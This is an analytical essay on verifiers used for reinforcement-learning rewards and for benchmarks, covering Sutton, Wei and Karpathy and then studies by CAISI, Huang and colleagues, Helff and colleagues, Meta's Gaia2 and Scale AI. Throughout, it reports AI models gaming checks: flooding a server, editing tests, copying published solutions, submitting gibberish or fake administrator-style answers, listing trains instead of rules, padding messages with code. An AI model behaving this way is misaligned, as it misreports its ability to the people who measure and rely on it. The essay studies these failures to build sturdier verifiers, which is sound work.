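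BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, makes a similar claim in a post encouraging people to write benchmarks for useful safety work, such as interpretability research or defending networks. Ocarina's *Evals and RL environments are the same thing* (2026) attributes the post to Adam Jones and Li-Lian Ang. They say that making a good evaluation is most of the work of building a training environment, because the evaluation's scoring rubric becomes the reward function. They also make the much stronger claim that its test cases become the training distribution. Ocarina's post concludes that firms selling evaluations are discarding training signal worth tens of thousands per environment.

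Prime Intellect and Ocarina both sell products built on the idea that training and evaluation need the same verifier. They are right about the software, since the same files run in both settings, but the score may be more trustworthy in one setting than in the other.

### Sutton, Wei and Karpathy on verification

Three well-known statements about verification often come up in this discussion. They support parts of the argument, but none of them establishes the conclusion.

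The oldest source is *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton proposes that an AI system can build up and keep only the knowledge it can check itself. The chess computer Deep Blue could verify that a move was good by searching through what might follow, but it never assessed its position-scoring function, which people had tuned. The backgammon program TD-Gammon assessed and improved its own scoring function, which Sutton counts as a major strength.

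Sutton's principle is about a system checking what it knows, not about an outside program marking its work. A language model trained on an engineer's unit tests is closer to Deep Blue, because it takes the scoring as given. Sutton also thought verification was hard, observing in a companion note from the day before that a short statement can take a lot of checking (Sutton, 2001). Anyone can say that a book is on the table, but spelling out even part of what would confirm it, such as how it feels to pick the book up, is complicated.

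The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, emphasises tasks that are easier to check than to solve. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Wei grants that other tasks are harder to check: anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that how easy it is to train AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A verifiable task has five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many can be checked at once, the verdict correlates tightly with quality, and it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

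Wei comes closest to linking the two uses, noting that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties. But the fourth requires only that the verifier's result correlate with solution quality, and Wei doesn't discuss gaming. The law concerns how easily training can raise a score. A verifier that accepts forged keys is just as fast and scalable as one that doesn't, and a model may learn to forge keys just as easily.

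Andrej Karpathy's post *Verifiability*, quoted in Willison (2025, 16 November), similarly predicts that AI will automate what people can verify, whereas older software automates what people can specify. For a model to practise a task, the environment must be resettable, so that the model can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can reward each attempt. Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks are mathematics, code, puzzles with correct answers, and "amount of time spent watching videos". Watching time is easy to measure and a system can learn to increase it, but a person who watches for longer isn't necessarily better off. "Verifiable" in this sense means that an automatic reward exists, whether or not it rewards the right thing.

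### Premise 1: a reward and a pass both mean that the model did the task

Training and evaluation need the same verifier for most pass-or-fail tasks, but they use its score differently. Group-relative training compares attempts with each other, so it mainly needs better attempts to score higher. A benchmark reports an absolute score, and readers rely on that value.

If a verifier again passes 2% of failures and rejects 10% of successes, at random, a model that truly succeeds 95% of the time will score $0.02 + 0.88 \times 0.95 = 85.6\%$. These errors are fine in a reward but misleading in a benchmark result, because a customer would conclude that the model fails about one time in seven when it really fails one time in twenty. The benchmark would still rank models correctly, so the errors matter more to a customer who wants to know how often a model will fail than to one who is choosing between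 models.

A developer may also want to measure something other than the reward. *RL Environments at Scale* (Brown, 2025) describes an environment in which an agent searches Wikipedia to answer questions. The environment's rubric can record, alongside the reward, quantities that don't contribute to it, so a developer could count the agent's searches without training it to search more or less.

### Premise 2: people optimise any score they act on

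Developers can optimise a benchmark score without training on the benchmark directly. Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on RLHF, describes in a lecture how they use benchmark scores to choose data mixes, training settings and which version of a model to release. Each decision keeps whatever scored well. Lambert also argues that popular benchmarks reflect the training practices of their time, from basic knowledge and chat style in 2022–23 to whole workplace tasks now. Brown similarly says in the podcast that teams already measure, change something and measure again, and that reinforcement learning automates this at scale.

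Repeated sampling can distort a score even if nobody changes anything. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which a model always solves 40 and never solves the other 60, and the verifier passes 2% of failed attempts at random. If the evaluator counts a task as solved when at least one of $k$ attempts passes, the expected score is

$$40 + 60\,(1 - 0.98^k)$$

This comes to 41.2 for one attempt, 51.0 for ten and 92.0 for a hundred. The model is no better at the tasks, but it has had more chances to benefit from a mistake. (If the verifier's mistakes were confined to a few badly written tasks, the inflation would stop once all of those had passed.)

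Choosing between models has a similar effect. If one model solves 60 of 100 tasks, and another solves 55 and passes 8 more by cheating, a buyer who looks only at the score will choose the second.

Still, the premise is too broad. A company might write fifty tasks, keep them secret, run one finished model on them once and never use them again. The company may act on the result, but nobody has selected the model or its prompt for scoring well on those tasks. An ordinary correlated verifier seems good enough here, as it would be for an opinion poll.

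### Pressure from inside the attempt

A capable agent may look for shortcuts during the test itself, which is a problem for this exception. The best public evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, which searched its own evaluation logs for cheating in 2025. CAISI used language models to review the transcripts, and people checked every successful case it reported.

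One of its benchmarks, CVE-Bench, asks an agent to exploit a known software flaw on a target server. The verifier repeatedly checks whether the attack has had a specified effect, such as making the server unresponsive. CAISI describes a task in which GPT-4o was meant to send the server into an infinite loop with a specially written request. Instead, the model overwhelmed the server with an endless stream of random data, and the verifier recorded a pass. Several other models also found ways around the intended flaw on CAISI's version of the benchmark.

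No one had trained GPT-4o on this server or picked it for its score there, but an agent with a terminal can do a small search by trying something, reading the output and trying something else. CVE-Bench's verifier runs continuously, so any effect that matches its check counts as a success.

On most of CAISI's benchmarks, successful cheating was rare. In SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five of the 498 tasks by fitting its code to the tests, and o3 passed two by finding a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix. An error of 1% or less wouldn't matter much for most purposes. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a secret string, CAISI found that GPT-5 used a solution published online in three cases and o3 did so in one.

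Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess worked. Several models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the scoring system restores the tests before running them. The scores were mostly accurate because the verifiers blocked these tricks. A private test with a weaker verifier would lack this protection, even if the company used it only once.

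A model may also bring habits from training into an evaluation. CAISI notes that models may have had chances to learn reward hacking before they reach an evaluator. It cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who altered common benchmarks so that no honest solution could pass. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

An evaluator can't easily make up for a weak verifier by questioning the model afterwards. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that asking a model whether it had cheated was not an effective check, and that reading its written reasoning was also insufficient.

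### Whose intention counts

It may seem unfair to say that GPT-4o cheated by sending a flood of data. CAISI admits that its earlier instructions for CVE-Bench never told the model it had to use the specified flaw. The model achieved the requested effect, and perhaps it had no indication that the method mattered.

CAISI argues that this is irrelevant to whether the measurement is valid. It counts a solution as cheating when the solution violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no explicit rule, and whatever the model understood or should have understood. The evaluator wanted to know whether the model could exploit a particular kind of flaw. Flooding a server with data is no evidence that it can, so the pass lacks external validity, meaning it won't predict how the model does on real flaws.

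CAISI's other argument is that loopholes distort comparisons between models. If one model uses a loophole and another works on the problem as intended, the benchmark penalises the second for following the instructions more closely. The difference in their scores then partly measures their willingness to use loopholes.

The same reasoning applies to a reward. A training update would reinforce the flood of data whether or not the model knew that it was a trick, and the developer would get a model that floods servers. So the first premise still seems to hold in its most important form, which is that a pass in either training or evaluation should mean that the model did what the task's author wanted.

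To meet this standard, the author must first decide what they want. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that agents could install software, and learned from published transcripts that other evaluators ran it offline. CAISI's old rules for CVE-Bench banned looking up "any additional information" about the flaw, although it thought agents could reasonably download the program's source code, as a human researcher would. It has since rewritten the rules to let agents download the source code and to require them to exploit the specified flaw.

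### Premise 3: a correlated score loses its meaning under pressure

Choosing prompts by an imperfect score can lead to a bad choice, but it doesn't always. Suppose a team compares several prompts, and each prompt's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. If the correlation between score and quality is $r$, a prompt that scores $d$ points above average has an expected true quality $r^2 d$ points above average. With a correlation of 0.9, the team can expect to keep 81% of the apparent gain. Choosing by score is therefore still sensible, even though the winning score is too high.

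Rare, large errors are more dangerous. If one prompt in a thousand leads the model to an exploit that passes every task, a team that tries five prompts will probably miss it. An automatic search through ten thousand prompts will almost certainly find such a prompt and select it because it scores highest.

Models don't always learn exploits quickly in training either. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained coding models with an insecure verifier and compared its rewards with those of a secure one. It varied the mix of exploits, the training settings and whether the model got feedback on a first attempt. The gap between the two rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself, and the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless explicitly prompted to look for hacks.

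This is evidence against treating hacking as inevitable, but it covers only the training runs that EleutherAI could study. A gap that grows slowly may still become large in a longer run. In Egashira's experiments, one trigger word ruined a model and another did limited damage, which suggests that results from one set of exploits may not apply to another.

### Premise 4: a benchmark needs the robustness of a reward

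Misra (2025) disagrees with this premise. Misra had advised developers to write many simple spot checks, each of which a good answer must pass but none of which proves that an answer is good. After DeepSeek's R1 showed how well reinforcement learning could work, Misra said this advice was wrong for evaluations that become training signals, which must be "bulletproof". Misra still considers spot checks great for a held-out score.

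That is reasonable for a team testing its own product, since trying a few prompts is unlikely to exploit flaws in the verifier. Requiring a verifier without exploitable flaws for every internal test would waste a lot of effort.

A well-known public benchmark is different, because its author doesn't know how much optimization pressure it will face. Other companies will run it for years, with models and harnesses that don't exist yet, and some of those models will have learned to exploit similar verifiers. A training team can watch its own run and stop it when something looks wrong. So a public benchmark probably needs to be about as robust as a training reward, and perhaps more so.

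Training can also help a benchmark's author test whether a verifier is robust. Brown says that some weaknesses appear only once optimisation begins, and recommends small training runs as part of designing an environment. The developer trains a model briefly, looks at what it has started to do, and revises the verifier.

### Premise 5: a verifier good enough for one use is good enough for the other

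The claim that training and evaluation need the same verifier is the weakest step in the argument. Even if a reward and a benchmark need equally robust verifiers, they don't need the same tasks or code, and a verifier that suits one may be unusable for the other.

If a laboratory trains a model on a benchmark of 100 theorems with a perfect proof checker until it can recite all 100 proofs, the model will score 100%. Every pass is a real success and there is no reward hacking, but the score is almost no evidence that the model can prove a new theorem. BlueDot's point about rubrics therefore doesn't support its suggestion that an evaluation's test cases become the training distribution. Reusing the rubric saves work, but once a model has trained on the test cases, they can no longer measure how well it handles new ones.

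Brown accepts the usual warning against overfitting to a test set, but published results don't always make clear whether the training and test data were separate. In the Wikipedia example, training raised a small model's score from about 55% to 89%. According to the write-up of Brown's 2025 talk, the talk doesn't specify the evaluation split, so however good the verifier is, a reader can't tell how much of the gain would carry over to new questions.

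There is an exception when people want the solution itself and don't care about the model's general ability. Wei gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better solutions to problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller ones. The training problem is also the test problem, which is fine because a smaller outer hexagon is valuable even if the system can do nothing else.

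Training and evaluation also differ in how fast the verifier needs to be. Wei's properties include checking a solution in seconds and checking many at once, which matter when a training run involves an enormous number of attempts. For a benchmark with a hundred tasks, experts can spend an hour on each answer. Their judgement might be an excellent measurement but far too slow to use as a reward.

Tests of dangerous abilities raise a further problem, because a developer may prefer a low score on them, whereas training rewards high scores. BlueDot estimates that about half of the evaluations companies publish with major models concern dangers such as help with bioweapons or cyberattacks. The most serious error in these tests is a false negative, in which the model can do the dangerous task but the verifier or the rules prevent the result from showing it. CAISI takes its coding tests fully offline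 but lets agents in its cyber tests install software and visit approved sites, partly to measure the most a model can do. A verifier that never passes a failure but rejects many successes might be a safe, if wasteful, reward, but it would be a poor test of whether a model is dangerous.

Finally, a benchmark that shares code with the training verifier also shares its bugs. If a model learns in training to write "ssh-rsa hello" into a file, a benchmark that uses the same three tests will count the fake key as progress. A held-out verifier that tries to log in with the key would catch it, even though both verifiers were meant to enforce the same standard.

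## Why a more accurate verifier can be a worse reward

The obvious way to choose between two verifiers is to run both on responses already marked correct or incorrect and keep the one that makes fewer mistakes. Researchers usually report the results as precision, the share of passed responses that are correct, and recall, the share of correct responses that pass. A perfectly sound verifier has 100% precision, and a perfectly complete one has 100% recall.

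Three teams trained models on their verifiers' scores, one in mathematics, one in logic puzzles and one in using phone apps. Each time, the model learned to produce false passes that testing the verifier on existing responses would probably have missed.

### Correct answers that rules reject

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied verifiers used to train models on mathematics. They took 1,000 questions from each of four training datasets and collected two responses to each question from a mix of weaker and stronger models. GPT-4o labelled all 8,000 responses by comparing them with the known answers. Two people checked a sample of 1,000 labels and agreed with GPT-4o almost every time.

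The team first tested three popular rule-based verifiers, programs that compare a model's final answer with the reference answer. On responses from a strong open model, all three had a precision of about 99% or more, so almost everything they passed was correct. Recall, the share of correct answers they passed, averaged 86% for the simplest program, which mostly compares strings of characters, and 92–93% for the two that can interpret mathematical notation. In one case, a verifier rejected the answer 45° when the reference answer was π/4, although the question asked for an angle and the two are equal.

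Recall was lower on answers from stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the harder questions that only those models can solve. It ranged from 78% to 88% on the most difficult of the four datasets, and from 35% to 58% on a separate set of questions from fields such as physics and finance. A laboratory that keeps the same rules while its models improve will therefore reject a growing share of correct answers.

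To recover some of these answers, the team built a hybrid verifier that applies the rules first and then uses a small language model to recheck whatever they reject. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on one of the datasets, DeepScaleR. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 41.0% before training, 55.0% after training with rules alone, and 57.3% after training with the hybrid. The language model in this hybrid had 1.5 billion parameters and no special training for verification.

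Longer training didn't close that 2.3-point gap. In Egashira's arithmetic experiment, the model could stop using the one format that the verifier rejected. In these datasets, the form the rules accept differs from question to question, so there is no single format for the model to avoid.

### The fine-tuned verifier

Huang and colleagues then trained the second-opinion model to verify better. They had it judge thousands of responses, kept the judgements that matched GPT-4o's, and fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of them. On the hardest cases, the labelled responses that the rules had rejected, its average precision rose from 68% to 73% and its average recall from 49% to 62%.

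The team tracked two scores during each training run. The training reward was the hybrid verifier's score. For the oracle reward, they regularly sampled 1,000 training questions, had the current model answer them, and graded the answers with GPT-4o. They did not use GPT-4o's grades in training, so it served as a held-out verifier.

With the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward and the oracle reward stayed close for about 450 steps. The training reward then jumped while the oracle reward did not, and towards the end of the run the oracle reward fell steeply. Accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed too. Even the best version of the model from this run averaged 55.6%, barely more than with rules alone.

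The model submitted answers that were just a single punctuation mark or a long string of gibberish, and the fine-tuned verifier reasoned that they were equivalent to the correct answer.

The same verifier failed in two other settings. On Skywork-OR1, another mathematics dataset, the curves separated at about step 400, and the trained model averaged 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for rules alone. On the science questions, they separated after about 200 steps. The trained model scored 35.9% on a test of graduate-level science, slightly below its score of 36.4% before training, while training with rules alone raised the score to 41.4%.

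Static tests gave almost no hint of this. On DeepScaleR, the hybrid with the unprepared model had a precision of 98.6% and a recall of 96.8%, while the hybrid with the fine-tuned model had 98.3% and 97.3%. These figures alone would have given a developer little reason to prefer either hybrid, but training with one produced the team's best average on that dataset, while training with the other collapsed.

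A more accurate verifier is not necessarily easier to exploit. The team also tried general-verifier and xVerify-3B, two models that other researchers had trained for verification. Both were much more accurate than the team's own verifier, and the curves stayed together with both. The table gives precision and recall on the hard cases, and results from a separate test with deliberately fake answers.

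| Second-opinion model | Precision | Recall | Average attack success | Exploited in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared 1.5B model | 68% | 49% | 12.3% | No |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 73% | 62% | 18.8% | Yes |
| general-verifier | 90% | 86% | 7.7% | No |
| xVerify-3B | 90% | 78% | 0.4% | No |

### Testing with fake answers

For the attack test, Huang and colleagues wrote 13 kinds of fake answer and paired them with 471 questions. Some fakes were single symbols or gibberish, like those the trained model had discovered. Others asserted that the answer was correct or imitated an instruction from the system's administrator. The attack success rate is the share of these fakes that a verifier accepted.

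In this small comparison, the attack success rate was a better guide than accuracy, since the model exploited only the verifier with the highest rate. But four verifiers are too few to establish a rule, and the rates for gibberish alone fit less well. The run that ended in gibberish used the fine-tuned verifier, yet gibberish fooled that verifier only 10.6% of the time, compared with 18.1% for general-verifier and 20.8% for the unprepared model.

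One reason may be that a fixed list of attacks measures how often they fool the verifier on average, whereas training can settle on whichever attack works best. A verifier that usually accepts one symbol but rejects five others will have a moderate average, but the model needs only that one symbol to exploit it. Chance probably matters too, because a model can't learn an exploit it never happens to try. Huang and colleagues suspect that the unprepared verifier held up only because Qwen2.5-7B wasn't strong enough to find its weaknesses, and they warn against treating such verifiers as safe.

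A larger judge isn't necessarily safer either. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B passed 1.2% of the fakes, while a math-specialised version of the same size passed 12.0%.

The two xVerify models, which give a verdict without writing out their reasoning first, had the best results. When xVerify-3B supplied the second opinion, the training and oracle rewards never differed by more than 0.004. The team suggests that written reasoning makes a verifier easier to fool, because a confident phrase in the response can carry over into the verifier's own argument. This is plausible, and model size doesn't explain the result, since even the xVerify model with half a billion parameters accepted only 0.1% of the fake answers. But xVerify was also trained on different data from the other verifiers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning.

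### Listing the cases instead of finding the rule

The mathematics exploits worked because a language model accepted nonsense as correct. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a verifier that is an ordinary program and does exactly what its developers wrote it to do.

Each puzzle describes several trains, the cars they pull, and whether each train goes east or west. The model must find a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". People can write the same rule in many ways, so the verifier applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle instead of comparing it with a reference rule. It checks that the rule picks out every eastbound train and no westbound ones.

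A model can pass this check without finding any rule. If train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west, the model can answer "train 0 goes east". That gives the right result for both trains, but it can't be used to predict where a new train will go.

Helff and colleagues separate the two kinds of answer by rechecking each one on a renamed copy of the puzzle. Train 0 might become t1 and its car c1, while colours, lengths and other properties stay the same. The puzzle is logically unchanged, so a rule about red cars still works, but an answer that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one. The test needs only the model's final answer, so it works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

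They tested a range of models on 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. GPT-5-nano took shortcuts on 368 puzzles and GPT-5 on 4. GPT-5-mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. More than 90% of all shortcuts were on the harder half of the puzzles. This fits the pattern Gupta and Joshi noted in training, where hacking returns most readily when models rarely earn reward honestly.

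Some of the shortcuts were written as rules whose condition merely named one car from each eastbound train. Helff and colleagues see this as a sign of pressure to conceal the exploit. A simpler explanation is that the instructions ask for a rule, so the model produces something in that form.

Because of these shortcuts, a benchmark that used only the original verifier would have wrongly ranked GPT-5-nano above GPT-5. GPT-5-nano found a real rule in only 3% of the 250 hardest puzzles but passed another 184 by listing trains, so it would have scored about 77%. GPT-5 found a real rule in half of these puzzles and took one shortcut, so it would have scored about 50%.

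The paper argues that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, since the GPT-4 models and the Ministral family took none. This comparison is weak evidence at best, because the researchers had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and several of the models they class as RLVR-trained took no shortcuts either. The open OLMo models give a cleaner comparison, because OLMo-3.1 32B differs from OLMo-3 32B mainly in having had more RLVR. The earlier version took no shortcuts and the later one took 13, only about 1% of the puzzles.

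A controlled experiment gives much stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on these puzzles for about 500 steps, with identical settings except for the verifier. One copy got its reward from the original puzzles and the other from the renamed ones, and they tracked both scores in both runs. In the run rewarded on the original puzzles, the scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original puzzles kept climbing while the score on the renamed ones levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. In the run rewarded on the renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero.

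The original verifier would probably have scored perfectly in a test on existing responses. The released 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, a close relative of the model in the experiment, took no shortcuts on the 1,000 puzzles. All of its answers that passed on the original puzzles also passed on the renamed ones, so an audit of those answers would have found no false passes.

Renaming removes the reward for one kind of shortcut, but other shortcuts could still earn it. A model could describe each eastbound train by its unique combination of properties and join the descriptions with "or". That answer would pass on both versions of the puzzle and still miss the general pattern. The near-zero gap in the second run can't rule this out, because one of the two scores compared came from the renamed puzzles. The researchers also acknowledge that the experiment covers only one type of puzzle and a fairly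 small model.

### A benchmark's verifier used as a reward

Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta that places an agent in a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and cab booking. Its developers intended the verifier for both benchmarking and reinforcement learning from the start. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) describe the benchmark in *GAIA2* as directly usable for RLVR, and they tried using it that way.

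For each scenario, an annotator writes a reference solution, the shortest list of actions that change something, such as sending an email or booking a cab. The verifier ignores steps that only read or search, so the agent can take any number of them. The verifier first checks that the agent used each tool that changes something the right number of times. It then tries to match every reference action with one of the agent's. Some details must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to. For free text, such as the body of a message, a language model judges whether the two versions are equivalent. The verifier also checks that the actions came in an allowed order and, where it matters, at the right time.

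The developers tested this verifier in two ways before relying on it. First, they made small changes to the reference solutions and checked that the verifier gave the expected verdict on both the original and altered versions. Reference solutions are known to succeed, so a change with a clear effect produces a new test case that nobody has to label. For example, sending a reply to the wrong email should turn a pass into a failure, but rewording the reply without changing its meaning should not.

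These tests are quick enough to repeat after every change to the verifier. But Froger and colleagues point out that the tests catch only behaviour someone has anticipated, and that an altered reference solution may look nothing like a real agent's work.

They therefore also labelled by hand 450 attempts at the benchmark by various models. The verifier's verdicts matched the human labels 98% of the time, with 99% precision and 95% recall. When they instead gave the same language model the agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt, its verdicts matched the labels only 72% of the time, and barely half of the attempts it passed were real successes. Splitting the job into exact checks and narrow questions evidently helped a lot.

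Training revealed a weakness in an early version of the verifier in search scenarios, where the agent has to find information and report it to the user. Only the final message counts in these scenarios, so the score depends almost entirely on the model that judges the text. The agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly elaborate fragments of code. The example the team published contains no meaningful information, but the judge model, apparently overwhelmed, passed it.

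The developers responded by adding a second question for the judge, about the message's general style rather than the task. *ARE* (2025), Meta's earlier paper on the software behind Gaia2, calls this a check for "global sanity". In follow-up training runs, the check stopped the exploit and the team saw no further hacking. Their account is brief and includes no reward curves, so it is hard to tell how much optimisation pressure the repaired verifier has withstood.

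Still, the episode supports Brown's advice to use small training runs when designing an environment. The flaw would also have affected the benchmark, because the same judge produces both the training reward and the benchmark score. A model that had learned a similar habit elsewhere could have passed Gaia2 tasks without answering the questions. The 450 labelled attempts were unlikely to reveal this, because they came from agents that were mostly trying to do the tasks.

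### Why a labelled sample misses the exploit

A verifier's precision and recall hold only for the kind of responses a developer measured them on, and training changes the responses. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, argues that the same is true of physical tasks, where a verifier's calibration at release no longer holds once a robot's control program has trained against it.

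A labelled sample the size of the one in the mathematics study can easily miss an exploit. Each training step in that study used 1,024 questions with eight attempts at each, or 8,192 responses, which is more than the labelled set contained. Suppose that a model initially submits a lone punctuation mark once in 100,000 responses. A set of 8,000 responses has about an 8% chance of containing at least one. Over 450 steps, the model generates about 3.7 million responses, so it would submit the mark about 37 times even if training did not change that rate. If the verifier passes 30% of these, about 11 earn a reward.

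Each of those rewards can have a large effect. On a hard question where the other seven attempts fail, the one that passes receives an advantage of $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.6$. A KL penalty might have delayed the collapse, but Huang and colleagues trained without one.

A larger sample would help only a little, because it would still miss the rarest exploits. A more accurate judge helps more, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a stronger judge of rubrics reduced hacking without eliminating it.

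Developers can learn more about a verifier before training by constructing responses to expose its errors than by sampling ordinary ones. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) searches for defects in a verifier before any model trains on it, using fuzzing, a software security method that tests a program with many unusual inputs. One such defect is a code verifier that accepts a program's printed output as proof that the program works. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) took a verifier whose correct verdicts were known exactly, damaged it in seven ways, and measured each version's errors on a grid of artificial cases before training models. The direction of the errors, together with a measure of how they affect selection, predicted the kind of result each training run produced.

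That result is promising, but the researchers had introduced the flaws themselves and knew the right verdict for every case. With a verifier like Gaia2's, someone would first have to think of testing it on messages full of meaningless code, and its developers learned about those messages from the agent.

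## How rubrics fail: misjudged criteria and missing criteria

Scores in Gaia2's search scenarios depend mostly on how a judge model evaluates one message. With a rubric, the judge answers many separate questions about each response, but a model can still exploit the rubric by getting credit for criteria it hasn't met, or by meeting the criteria with a response that is worse in ways the rubric hardly measures.

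### From criteria to a score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in *Rubrics as Rewards*. For each question, a language model uses a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria and labels each by importance. The researchers turn these labels into weights, such as 1.0 for an essential criterion and 0.3 for an optional one. During training, a judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric with a single criterion that a program can check is an ordinary pass-or-fail verifier.

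Some rubrics also give negative weights to things a response should avoid. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion describes the response and 0 if not. The reward is then

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

so a response earns credit both for its good features and for the absence of bad ones.

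Suppose a pregnant user asks why a blood test shows low haemoglobin. The table shows how three answers score on a made-up rubric, assuming a perfect judge. The short answer is accurate but lists no symptoms. The long one covers everything but wrongly warns that iron tablets are dangerous in pregnancy. The vague one says only that changes in the blood are common, that symptoms vary and that the user should see a doctor.

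| Criterion | Weight | Short | Long | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that plasma increases more than red cells, which dilutes the blood | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lists at least three symptoms of anaemia | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Advises the user to see a healthcare provider | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains no medically incorrect statements | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

A careless judge might accept "changes in the blood" as the explanation and "symptoms vary" as the list, and so give the vague answer a score of 1.0. This is a verifier failure, because the judge misapplies the standard. A better judge would give the answer 0.3.

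The long answer's score of 0.9 comes from a specification failure. Every verdict is correct, but the rubric gives three times as much weight to listing symptoms as to avoiding false medical claims. A better judge can't fix this; the criteria, their weights or the rule that combines them must change.

### Scale AI's experiment with weak and strong judges

In May 2026 the data company Scale AI published *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which measures the two faults separately. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on either about 12,500 medical questions or about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. They did two runs in each field, changing only the judge. One run used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, and the other used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

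A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as a held-out verifier. They graded the same responses against the same rubrics as the training judge, but their grades were never used as rewards. A criterion counted as met only if all three agreed that it was. Since everything else was the same, any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's must come from the judges.

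To track false credit during training, the team defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they had the current model answer 300 test questions. Let $N_k$ be 1 if the training judge credits criterion $k$ now but did not credit it 25 steps earlier, and let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

where the sums run over every criterion of every test question. If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. One dissenting panel member is enough to keep a credit out of the numerator, so the measure is conservative.

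| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These rates are much higher than the judges' ordinary error rates. On the original model's responses, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria, but 39% of the first new credits in training were false. The rate can also rise without the model getting any better at exploiting the judge's mistakes. If real improvements run out while the judge keeps making mistakes at the same pace, false credits will make up a growing share of new credits.

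The scores are therefore better evidence of harm. In medicine with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 24.6% to about 37.9% partway through training, then slipped to 36.0% by step 450, while the score given by the weak judge kept rising. The team also tested the medical models on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The original model scored 21.4%. Training with the weak judge raised the score to 29.3% at step 200, but it fell to 27.7% by step 450, a loss of about a fifth of the gain. (The paper's text puts the loss at a quarter, which doesn't match its step-by-step scores.) With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450.

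Larger models had the same problem. When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the panel's scores were higher, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same divergence in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In a medical run with the largest model, the score given by GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%, while the score given by Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined. They point out that a judge that was merely stricter would lower the whole curve by a constant amount, which wouldn't make it turn down while the other kept rising.

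### How judges give false credit

Scale AI's researchers collected 53,447 false credits from their four main runs. For each one, they gave GPT-5.4 the training judge's and the panel's explanations and asked which requirement the training judge had failed to enforce. A smaller model then sorted the answers into three types.

In the most common type, with 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a compound criterion, such as one that gave only one of two required pieces of advice. In another 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as if the response had stated it, often because it could infer the point from context. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted a related concept or merely the right topic instead of a precise match.

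The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. The researchers conclude that these are general limitations of rubric judging rather than weaknesses of one particular model. They may be right, but the same pair of models classified all the mistakes, and biases in their classifications could have made the proportions look more alike than they were.

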